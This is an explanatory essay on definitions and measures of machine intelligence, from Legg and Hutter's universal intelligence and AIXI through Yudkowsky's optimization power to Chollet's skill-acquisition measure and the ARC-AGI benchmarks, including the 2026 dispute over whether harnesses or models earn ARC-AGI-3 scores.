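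## The goal-achievement view: intelligence as success across many environments

IQ and g both come from comparing people with other people, and both are hard to apply to machines. Some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the average machine changes with every new product. A good IQ score is also less informative about a machine. People who are good at completing number series usually have other skills too, but a programmer can write a program that completes number series and does nothing else. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe gave IQ tests to some simple programs, which scored about as well as a human would.

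In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without a comparison group. They gathered definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program.

### From a definition to a formula

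In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter use rewards because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog or a simple program. (The drawback, familiar from research on animals, is that such a test mixes up the ability to solve a task with the ability to find out what the task is.)

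In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

Adding up rewards requires deciding when to stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at 0.2 per round and then earns 1.0. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by including only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment then sets how much early and late rewards count, and the agent's expected total, V, always lies between 0 and 1.

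Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" is every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those with random events. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but continues with 58. IQ tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward people for using Occam's razor. Giving simple environments more weight means that agents that use it will also score better on average.

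The average matters because an intelligent choice can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, and the questioner then shoots the player, as planned from the start. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have said no and survived.

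To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long string of random digits has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string itself will print it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K). The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

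Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.

Here is a toy case with only three environments. The complexities are made up, and far too small for chess.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing the same button | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
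| Win at chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 0.1/8 + 0.1/32 + 1.0/1024, or about 0.017. The generalist scores 0.9/8 + 0.6/32 + 0.1/1024, or about 0.131, nearly eight times as much, even though it plays chess badly.

Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. They rank it below a very basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations. That learner can't solve the alternating game, because its table leaves out its own previous action. A learner that remembers the last two rounds can, so it ranks higher. One that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. In a playground where climbing the slide earns no reward and sliding down earns sixteen times as much as resting at the bottom, only the planner will climb. Legg and Hutter admit that beyond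 such simple cases, it is usually hard to establish which of two agents scores higher. They don't know where a human would rank, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing what our own senses deliver.

Simple environments get far more weight than complex ones, which *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) counts as a bias. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. The bias is a little less severe than the formula suggests, because each extra bit allows up to twice as many programs, so complex environments weigh more as a group than they do individually. But an agent could still fail nearly every task we would consider demanding and lose very little of its score.

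### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined some years earlier, achieves the highest possible score under the formula. Before every action, AIXI considers all computable environments that fit what has happened so far and weights each by its simplicity. It works out every possible future in each environment and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent has maximal intelligence in this sense exactly when it makes the best possible decisions given those starting weights. This is hardly surprising, because Legg and Hutter built the measure from the equations for AIXI.

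No computer can run AIXI, and nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because both depend on K. To know K for certain, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and some programs run forever though nobody can prove it. Legg and Hutter respond that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, but in practice they check for a limited number of patterns. If they defined randomness by those checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

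This is a reasonable defence. Kelvin defined temperature with an engine that nobody can build, and the definition became useful once gas thermometers approximated it. The usefulness of universal intelligence likewise depends on whether anyone has found a practical test that approximates it.

### Three attempts at a test

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published a related test, the C-test, in 1998, before Legg and Hutter's definition. It consists of letter series like those in IQ tests. An easy item is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where two series alternate and the next letter is g. The first has a complexity of 9 and the second of 12. In item response theory, psychologists estimate an item's difficulty from people's answers, but the C-test's difficulties are calculated without test-takers. Hernández-Orallo made this calculation possible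 by using Leonid Levin's variant of K, which also counts how long the program runs. He also kept only items whose best explanation is clearly simpler than any other. According to Legg and Hutter, people who took the test got intuitively reasonable results. Their main criticism is that test-takers only watch and predict a series, while success in the world also requires trying things out.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) approximate the measure more directly by generating environments from random programs. If a coin flip decides each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of length n is 2^(−n), so short programs turn up more often and no separate weighting is needed. An agent's score, called its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is its average reward over the sampled environments.

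They wrote the environments in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, and added a ninth symbol that produces random values. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, since in practice a program that runs far too long is no different from one that runs forever. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random gets zero.

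With 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. From lowest to highest, they were the random agent, an agent that only tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. MC-AIXI did worse relative to the other agents in shorter trials, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Its score rose when it searched further before each move.

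This result is encouraging, but only as it was encouraging that early thermometers read higher in summer. Legg and Veness write that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct, and they compared only agents whose order they believed they already knew. They also examined the test's bias towards simple environments. Programs of up to ten symbols made up almost 40% of the environments. A significant share had twenty or more, but a twenty-symbol program is only about 65 bits long. They found very short programs uninteresting as environments, and many thirty-symbol programs incomprehensible.

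The choice of zero also affects what the scores mean. AIQ gives a random agent 0, but other versions of universal intelligence give it 1/2. Suppose two agents score 0.6 and 0.75 on a scale where random behaviour earns 0.5, so the second score is 25% higher. If we stretch the scale so that random behaviour earns 0 and the maximum stays at 1, the scores become 0.2 and 0.5, and the second is two and a half times the first. Whether one agent is "twice as intelligent" as another therefore depends on where the scale puts zero, just as "twice as hot" does when temperature is measured in degrees Celsius.

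### One test for people and a simple algorithm

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) measured people and a machine on the same scale. The researchers tested 20 doctoral students and staff from a university department, and gave each person's set of exercises to a Q-learning program as well. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The researchers described it as not very intelligent.

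Each exercise took place in a small network of cells, from three in the first exercise to nine in the seventh. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved around in fixed repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The players had to work out which character was which and where to go. Human players saw coloured squares and neutral symbols that didn't reveal which character was Evil. They had 350 moves in all, enough for about twenty minutes.

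Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and acting at random would earn 0 on average. The humans averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, a human lead of more than about 0.05 is unlikely, though with 20 people the result doesn't prove the two were equal.

Both the humans and the program scored lower on more complex patterns, as the theory predicted. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for the humans and −0.44 for the program. But the test still failed to distinguish people in a university department from a program a few lines long.

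The program had several advantages. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings and chosen the best for this kind of task, and they could wipe its memory between exercises, which they couldn't do with people. But they doubted that longer or harder exercises would help the humans, who already found some of the patterns very difficult. They mainly blamed the choice of environments. When simple environments get most of the weight, patterns are short and there is little room for rich interaction, for building on earlier knowledge or for dealing with others. They concluded that a better test would give more weight to environments that allow these things. A follow-up, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), put several learning algorithms together in cooperative and competitive situations.

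Legg and Veness had another explanation, which was that the environments in this experiment suited algorithms better than people. The environments were small networks with randomly chosen connections and patterns, rather than ones generated by random programs in a general-purpose language. That explanation may be right, but it doesn't help the theory much. If two fairly natural ways of choosing simple environments can lead to different conclusions about whether people are more intelligent than Q-learning, the results depend heavily on how the environments are chosen.

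### The ranking depends on the reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In the toy case above, suppose we switch to a machine that has the rules of chess built in but needs a long program to describe a button. Winning at chess now has a complexity of 3, and pressing the same button has a complexity of 10. The specialist's score rises from 0.017 to 0.128 and the generalist's falls from 0.131 to 0.032, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

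Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other given a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program. For many purposes this hardly matters. A hundred bits, for example, make little difference to the complexity of a file a billion bits long. But the weights in the formula are powers of two, so even a ten-bit change in K can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000.

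Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly the choice of reference machine can distort scores. They construct a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to one environment, where the agent's first action leads either to the maximum reward forever ("heaven") or to no reward forever ("hell"). An agent that picks the right action scores above 0.999, and one that picks the wrong action scores below 0.001. AIXI, the most intelligent possible agent, therefore scores below 0.001 if they build the machine so that its usual first action is the wrong one.

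A more elaborate machine permanently stops rewarding any agent that departs from a chosen way of behaving. With the right machine, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

Dropping the weights and settling for a partial order doesn't avoid the problem either, because no agent would then rank above another. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in all computable environments and better in some. Whenever two agents eventually act differently, one environment rewards the first agent's action at that point and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse.

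Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of reference machine can change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions choosing the machine with the fewest states. This would exclude many rigged machines, but complexity can be counted in different ways, and picking one is the same kind of choice as picking a machine. Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines by looking at how easily machines imitate each other, but he proved that his method has no solution.

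Another idea is to require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. But the heaven-and-hell machine can run any program of the standard machine with about ten extra bits, so it isn't very exotic by this criterion. Leike and Hutter add that somebody would still have to choose the standard machine.

Legg and Veness reply that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score well on any machine if they could practise on sample environments before the test. This answers the heaven-and-hell example, since an agent that has been to hell in practice can choose differently in the test. It doesn't help with the weaker agents we have. For those, Legg and Veness rely on experimental results. The first machine they tried gave a sensible order, which stayed the same when they changed the number of symbols or swapped the positions of observation and reward. But these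 were minor changes to one machine, and other changes might still alter the order, just as Regnault found that mercury thermometers could agree until the type of glass was changed.

Legg and Veness also consider a machine whose structure resembles the real world, so that the weight of each challenge reflects how likely an agent is to meet it. This seems the most promising reply, because it would stop hell from getting 99.9% of the weight and would give weight to the social and cumulative tasks that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues missed. But the measure would no longer follow from the idea of computation alone, because someone would have to decide which part of the world to model, much as psychologists decide which tasks belong in a battery.

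### No charge for computing power

Universal intelligence does not account for how much computation an agent uses. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits as long as the agent needs. An agent that answers in a second and one that answers in a million years get the same score if they give the same answers.

Many other definitions include efficiency. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter consider this addition either unnecessary or wrong. They argue that all real systems have limited resources, so those that waste them will achieve less anyway. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

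The opposite case is harder for Legg and Hutter. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Leike and Hutter show that such a table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do in the early rounds, where nearly all the reward is. Legg and Hutter are willing to accept this, because they care that a machine solves a huge range of problems, however it does so. Their measure favors agents that learn from few observations, since slow learners miss out on reward. But an agent gets as much credit for ready-made answers as for answers it had to find. François Chollet later proposed a measure that corrects for what a system already knew.

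### Optimization power

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that starts from the result an agent achieves instead of from a list of environments. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he describes a powerful intelligence as one that steers the world into states it prefers. To measure how well it steers, list all possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's preferences. Then count those that are at least as good as the one it achieved, divide by the total, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

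Optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

If somebody wants ten books in alphabetical order, only one of the 3,628,800 possible arrangements is perfect, so achieving it is worth log₂ 3,628,800, or 21.8 bits. If the person prefers arrangements with fewer pairs out of order, a result with one neighbouring pair swapped is worth 18.5 bits, because ten arrangements are at least as good (the perfect one and the nine with a single neighbouring pair swapped). An arrangement in the better half of all arrangements is worth at least 1 bit, and each further bit halves the share of arrangements that are at least as good.

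The measure uses only the order of the agent's preferences, so it makes no difference whether the agent finds the best outcome slightly better than the second best or a thousand times better. Yet the result has a unit, the bit, and a zero, the score for the worst possible outcome, so it looks like a ratio scale derived from a ranking. The extra information comes from the second input, the measure over outcomes, which sets how much each outcome counts towards the total.

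For ten books it is natural to count every arrangement once, but often there is no such obvious choice. Suppose a player scores 90 in a game with final scores from 0 to 100. If we count each final score once, 11 of the 101 possible results are at least as good, and the player has exerted 3.2 bits. If we instead count sequences of moves, and only one in a million leads to 90 or more, the player has exerted 20 bits. As with the reference machine, somebody has to choose a weighting that the theory does not supply.

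The preference ordering creates a different difficulty. After any sequence of 30 coin flips, we could suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that we should assume a mind with preferences only if describing what it wants and how powerful it is makes our overall description of events shorter. It doesn't for the coin flips, because stating what the mind wants takes as long as stating the sequence. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads doesn't help either, because "it always lands heads" is simpler and predicts the same thing.

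That works best when an agent pursues the same goal repeatedly. We can infer what a chess player wants from the first few games and then test the inference on later ones. It works much less well when someone achieves something unusual only once. One reader of the post pointed out that a small number of bits can be evidence against an optimizer. If any optimizer would have exerted at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome suggests that there was none, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 times. Another reader objected that the measure doesn't account for how many attempts the process needed.

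### Hanson's question about wealth and power

The economist Robin Hanson asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. A billionaire who wants a house on a particular hill can pay to have one built. Very few of the possible arrangements of the materials would be as good, so the billionaire would be credited with an enormous number of bits just for paying.

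Yudkowsky replied that he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw optimization power in a single domain. "Efficient" means dividing the optimization by the resources used, which lowers the billionaire's score. "Cross-domain" means that it has to work for many kinds of problem, so skill at chess alone doesn't make Deep Blue highly intelligent.

Dividing by resources is also a reasonable response to brute force. A program that tries 1,024 random arrangements and keeps the best will exert about 10 bits, and one that tries about a million will exert about 20, without being any cleverer. But the first program gets about one bit per 100 attempts and the second about one bit per 50,000, so dividing makes the same method look roughly 500 times less intelligent when it runs for longer. This happens because bits grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts, while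 resources grow in proportion to it. Efficiency figures are therefore comparable only between systems that use similar amounts of resources or get similar results.

We must also decide what to count as a resource and how to add up money, time, energy and computing. Economics, Hanson's field, offers an alternative, which is to measure productivity by comparing the value of what someone produces with the cost of what they use. Market prices put both in the same unit. A billionaire who spends $10 million on a house worth $10 million has shown no special productivity. Prices would also solve the problem of breadth, because we could use them to weight writing contracts relative to repairing roofs.

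Productivity in money terms depends on prices, which depend on much besides ability. If cheap translation software halves what translators can charge, a translator who works exactly as before becomes half as productive without becoming any less intelligent. Somebody who owns the only well in a village can be very productive by this measure without being clever. A crow that bends a wire into a hook sells nothing, so the measure doesn't apply to it. Productivity is a good measure of what a system is worth to an economy at a given time. It separates intelligence from inherited wealth better than raw bits do, but market power again affects the result.

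One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence. If so, the bits in the billionaire's house are real but belong mainly to the architect and the builders. This seems right, and it explains why the score of a whole firm or society may be easier to interpret than an individual owner's. But it leaves open how to divide the credit when people, tools and money work together. The same question arises with machines. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue's programmers can regard it as a single achievement, while for the program every game is a new problem.

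Universal intelligence handles wealth better because every agent enters a given environment in the same starting position, with the same actions available, so a rich agent can't bring its money along. It can still bring any amount of computing power. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky later moved on to how quickly machine intelligence might grow, and it has since been collected in a book.

### Later measures of optimization

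Later writers have tried to repair the choice of measure over outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several proposals, introduces a default, meaning the probabilities of the various outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. If a gardener wants ten plants to survive the summer, counting every combination of living and dead plants once gives 1,024 outcomes, so ten living plants are worth 10 bits. But if heavy rain would have given each plant a 90% chance of surviving without watering, all ten would have survived 35% of the time, and against this default the gardener gets only 1.5 bits. The default removes credit for what would have happened anyway, but we need to know what that is and which kind of inaction to compare with.

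*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* defines optimizing a system as reducing the expected number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. If the code gives shorter descriptions to better states, pushing the system towards those states shortens the expected description. The lengths can also express how much better one state is than another, which Yudkowsky's count of outcomes leaves out. But the result depends on the code, and choosing a code amounts to choosing both the preferences and the measure.

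*Order-theoretic optimization* defines optimization by an order on a system's states and warns against assuming that the order is anyone's preference. On such a definition, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley optimizes for low height, and we can calculate how many bits of optimization it exerts. This makes the concept more general and easier to apply, because we don't have to identify a preference first. It also moves the concept further from intelligence, because the number of bits no longer distinguishes a process that would find another way if we blocked its path from one that would stop.

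## The learning-efficiency view: intelligence as how little it takes to acquire a skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a measure that gives a system less credit the more it already knew at the start. He thinks that intelligence lies in acquiring skills, and that the skills are only its product.

### Two ways to buy skill

When a person plays chess well, we can reasonably infer that they are intelligent, because they must have learned the game using abilities that also work for many other things. We can't infer the same about Deep Blue, because its programmers built the ability to play chess into it. The same is true of a program written to solve one kind of IQ puzzle, where, as Chollet puts it, the only intelligence at work is the engineer's.

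Developers can also increase a system's skill by giving it more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations and a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. It hardly generalizes, meaning it can't deal with situations unlike those it has stored. But it can play any video game well if its developers generate enough examples. OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players at the game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

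These cases show that high skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, but not that intelligence is only efficient learning. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) likes Chollet's definition but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by "intelligence". An old judge may learn new games slowly and still give better advice than a quick student, and psychologists count the knowledge behind that advice as crystallized ability. Chollet wants a definition that is useful to AI researchers and doesn't claim that his is the one true definition.

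### Building the formula

Chollet starts with a **scope**, the set of tasks on which we want to compare systems. Legg and Hutter included every computable environment. Chollet objects that even people are specialists. They are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest known methods at finding the longest route. He recommends tasks that matter to people, and gives each task a value, ω, for how much we care about skill at it. He acknowledges that these values are subjective. Universal intelligence requires a similar choice, but it is implicit in the reference machine.

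**Skill**, θ, is the average score on new situations from a task. Chollet attributes skill to the program the learner produces, and intelligence to the learner.

**Generalization difficulty**, GD, is about how much the test differs from the training. Suppose a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if x is above zero". The next point is −0.1, and its correct label is "true", so the rule fails. A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, but that program takes longer to write down. GD is the share of a good solution that we would still have to supply if we already had the simplest training rule and the learner in its initial state:

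GD = K(solution | training rule, initial learner) / K(solution)

K is the length of the shortest program, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, and the bar means "given". If the training rule already works in the test, GD is 0. (Chollet's wording describes GD as the share that the training rule explains, but his formula gives the share it leaves unexplained.)

For the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the simplest rule that fits also gives the right continuation, so GD is zero and a learner gets no credit for finding it, though it would get credit under universal intelligence. Chollet accepts this, arguing that preparing for surprises requires keeping information that the shortest summary of the past would discard. That is a good point about surprises, but it seems wrong to give no credit when finding the shortest rule is the hard part.

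**Priors**, P, are the share of the solution that the learner already has at the start:

P = [K(solution) − K(solution | initial learner)] / K(solution)

Only relevant knowledge counts. An encyclopedia of birds in the learner's memory adds almost nothing to P for chess.

**Experience**, E, adds up the new and relevant information in each training step, again as a share of the solution. If a fast learner absorbs everything in the first ten steps of a 100-step course, the remaining 90 add nothing to its E, whereas all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them.

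Putting these together gives

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

where the sum runs over the courses of training, C, that bring the learner to the required skill, and p(C) is the probability of each. A learner that gets there only half the time therefore earns about half the credit.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two programs learn a new board game. For each, the shortest program that plays at its final level is 1,000 bits long. Program A's developers built in 800 of those bits. It also absorbs training slowly, so its training offers a total of 700 bits of information, some of it repeated. Program B starts with 200 bits and uses 1,000 bits of experience. Both always reach their final level, and ω is 1.

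| | Skill (share of games won) | GD | P | E | Skill × GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Program B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

A wins far more often, but B is about four times as intelligent by this measure. Without GD, A would still lead by 0.6 to 0.5, even after dividing by priors and experience. A's built-in knowledge lowers its score twice, by adding to its priors and by leaving it less to work out, which lowers GD. A system that starts with the complete solution has a GD of zero and so scores zero.

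Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because they depend on K and on the choice of reference machine. The skill scores also come in different units, such as games won or points, and the subjective ω has to make them comparable. So "four times as intelligent" is no better founded here than it was for universal intelligence. For practical comparisons, Chollet suggests choosing systems with similar priors, setting a skill level they can all reach, and checking which one reaches it with the least experience. He leaves computing time and energy out of the formula, but says others could add them.

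### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, for such comparisons. It has 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, then a new "before" grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the missing "after".

In one puzzle, the "before" grid contains a red obstacle and the start of a diagonal line. In the "after" grid, the line continues until it hits the obstacle, then rebounds in another direction. To solve the test grid, a solver must draw every cell of the path correctly. Copying the positions from an example would fail if the obstacle were in a different place.

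Chollet tried to hold experience fixed by giving about three examples per puzzle. He and his helpers made most puzzles by hand, because developers could have reconstructed a puzzle-generating program and used it to produce unlimited practice material. He kept 200 of the 600 test puzzles secret. To hold priors fixed, he avoided language and symbols such as arrows, and relied on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to be born with. The rebounding line, for instance, depends on the idea that objects affect each other by touching.

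The score is the share of puzzles solved, so it leaves out most of the formula. No version of ARC calculates a puzzle's generalization difficulty, measures an individual test-taker's priors, or weights puzzles by how much we value them. Chollet also admitted that the list of innate assumptions was uncertain and that nobody had yet established whether ARC scores predict anything else.

In 2019 he knew of no machine learning technique that could make progress on the puzzles. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-preview later reached 75% at $200 per puzzle and 88% at over $1,000. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then matched the 75% for about 49 cents, a 400-fold fall in price. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in its 2025 competition solved 24% at 20 cents per puzzle.

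The best models now score close to the maximum on both versions. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that these scores matched earlier records at slightly higher cost. GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both, and the blogger Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes its cost per puzzle as negligible.

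### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

Chollet suggested in 2019 that a better test would let people and machines interact with a task and would count how much feedback they needed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released such a test in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official testing and 55 private ones for competitions. Players get no instructions and have to discover what the actions do, what they control and how to win. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

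For each completed level, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score as

(human actions / player's actions)²

with a maximum of 115%. A player who takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1%, and one who takes 20 gets 25%. So a fivefold gain in efficiency raises the score 25-fold, which makes progress look more sudden than it would on an unsquared scale. At the other end, someone who needs half as many actions as the baseline would get 400% if there were no maximum.

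Accounts also differ on which humans set the baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* uses the "upper-median best" player, while The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it at launch as the second-best of ten first-time players. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and a mid-ranked player needed 30, a machine that needed 40 would score 25% against the second-best player and 56% against the mid-ranked one.

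The number of actions a player takes approximates Chollet's E more closely than a fixed number of examples does, but still imperfectly. A player who has understood a level still has to walk to the exit, and those steps count although the player learns nothing from them. Thinking isn't counted, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a system can consider a million moves before it makes one.

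Scores rose very quickly during 2026. ARC Prize reported the latest result on 3 September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All scores in this table come from the test set-up that ARC Prize uses for every provider.

| Model | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Alberto |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Alberto |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Alberto |
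| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize |

### Does the score belong to the model or to its harness?

Astra has a second score from the same day, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and instructions during a test.

The dispute began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company described being puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the model again with its reasoning preserved and with long histories condensed instead of cut off, and reported 38.3%. (That is nearly five times 7.8%, while OpenAI's title speaks of tripling, so the two figures may not come from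 the same set of games.)

Chollet replied that harnesses are unfair if they are built for the benchmark or include knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that companies report the settings and the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* took this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

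ARC Prize now reports two results. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains, also preserves reasoning and condenses long conversations. These are Astra's scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
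|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

If each total covers all 55 games, the best run cost about $475 per game in the Standard harness and $340 in the adapter. ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

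TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which it had made itself, because the scores come from different harnesses. In the same harness, the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still enormous.

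TNW is right about the comparison, but its title overstates the case. The adapter contains no strategy for any game, and it doesn't play. In an earlier experiment, a hand-made harness did supply the skill, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Chollet's formula suggests a way to tell these cases apart. It treats everything present at the start as part of the learner, so the harness belongs to the system under test, and the system is penalized for how much of the solution the harness already contains. By that standard, a hand-made strategy counts against the system but a working memory does not. The Standard harness remains the better choice for comparing providers because it is the same for all of them. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move.

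At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the result a step change in how efficiently a frontier model learns to solve new environments.

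### What a model brings from its training

Whether Astra learned efficiently depends on what it already knew. The action count starts when the game starts, so it leaves out everything the model learned while training on a large part of the internet. Chollet wrote in 2019 that developers shouldn't use such a test for systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes.

One reply is that his definition counts only relevant knowledge, and a model can't have memorised the solution to a secret game. But it may have practised on games that work similarly. Claude Opus 5 was the first leading Anthropic model whose developers could have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 while building it, and The Decoder suspects that targeted training explains part of its lead. ARC Prize credits better reasoning. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, where it improved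 much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

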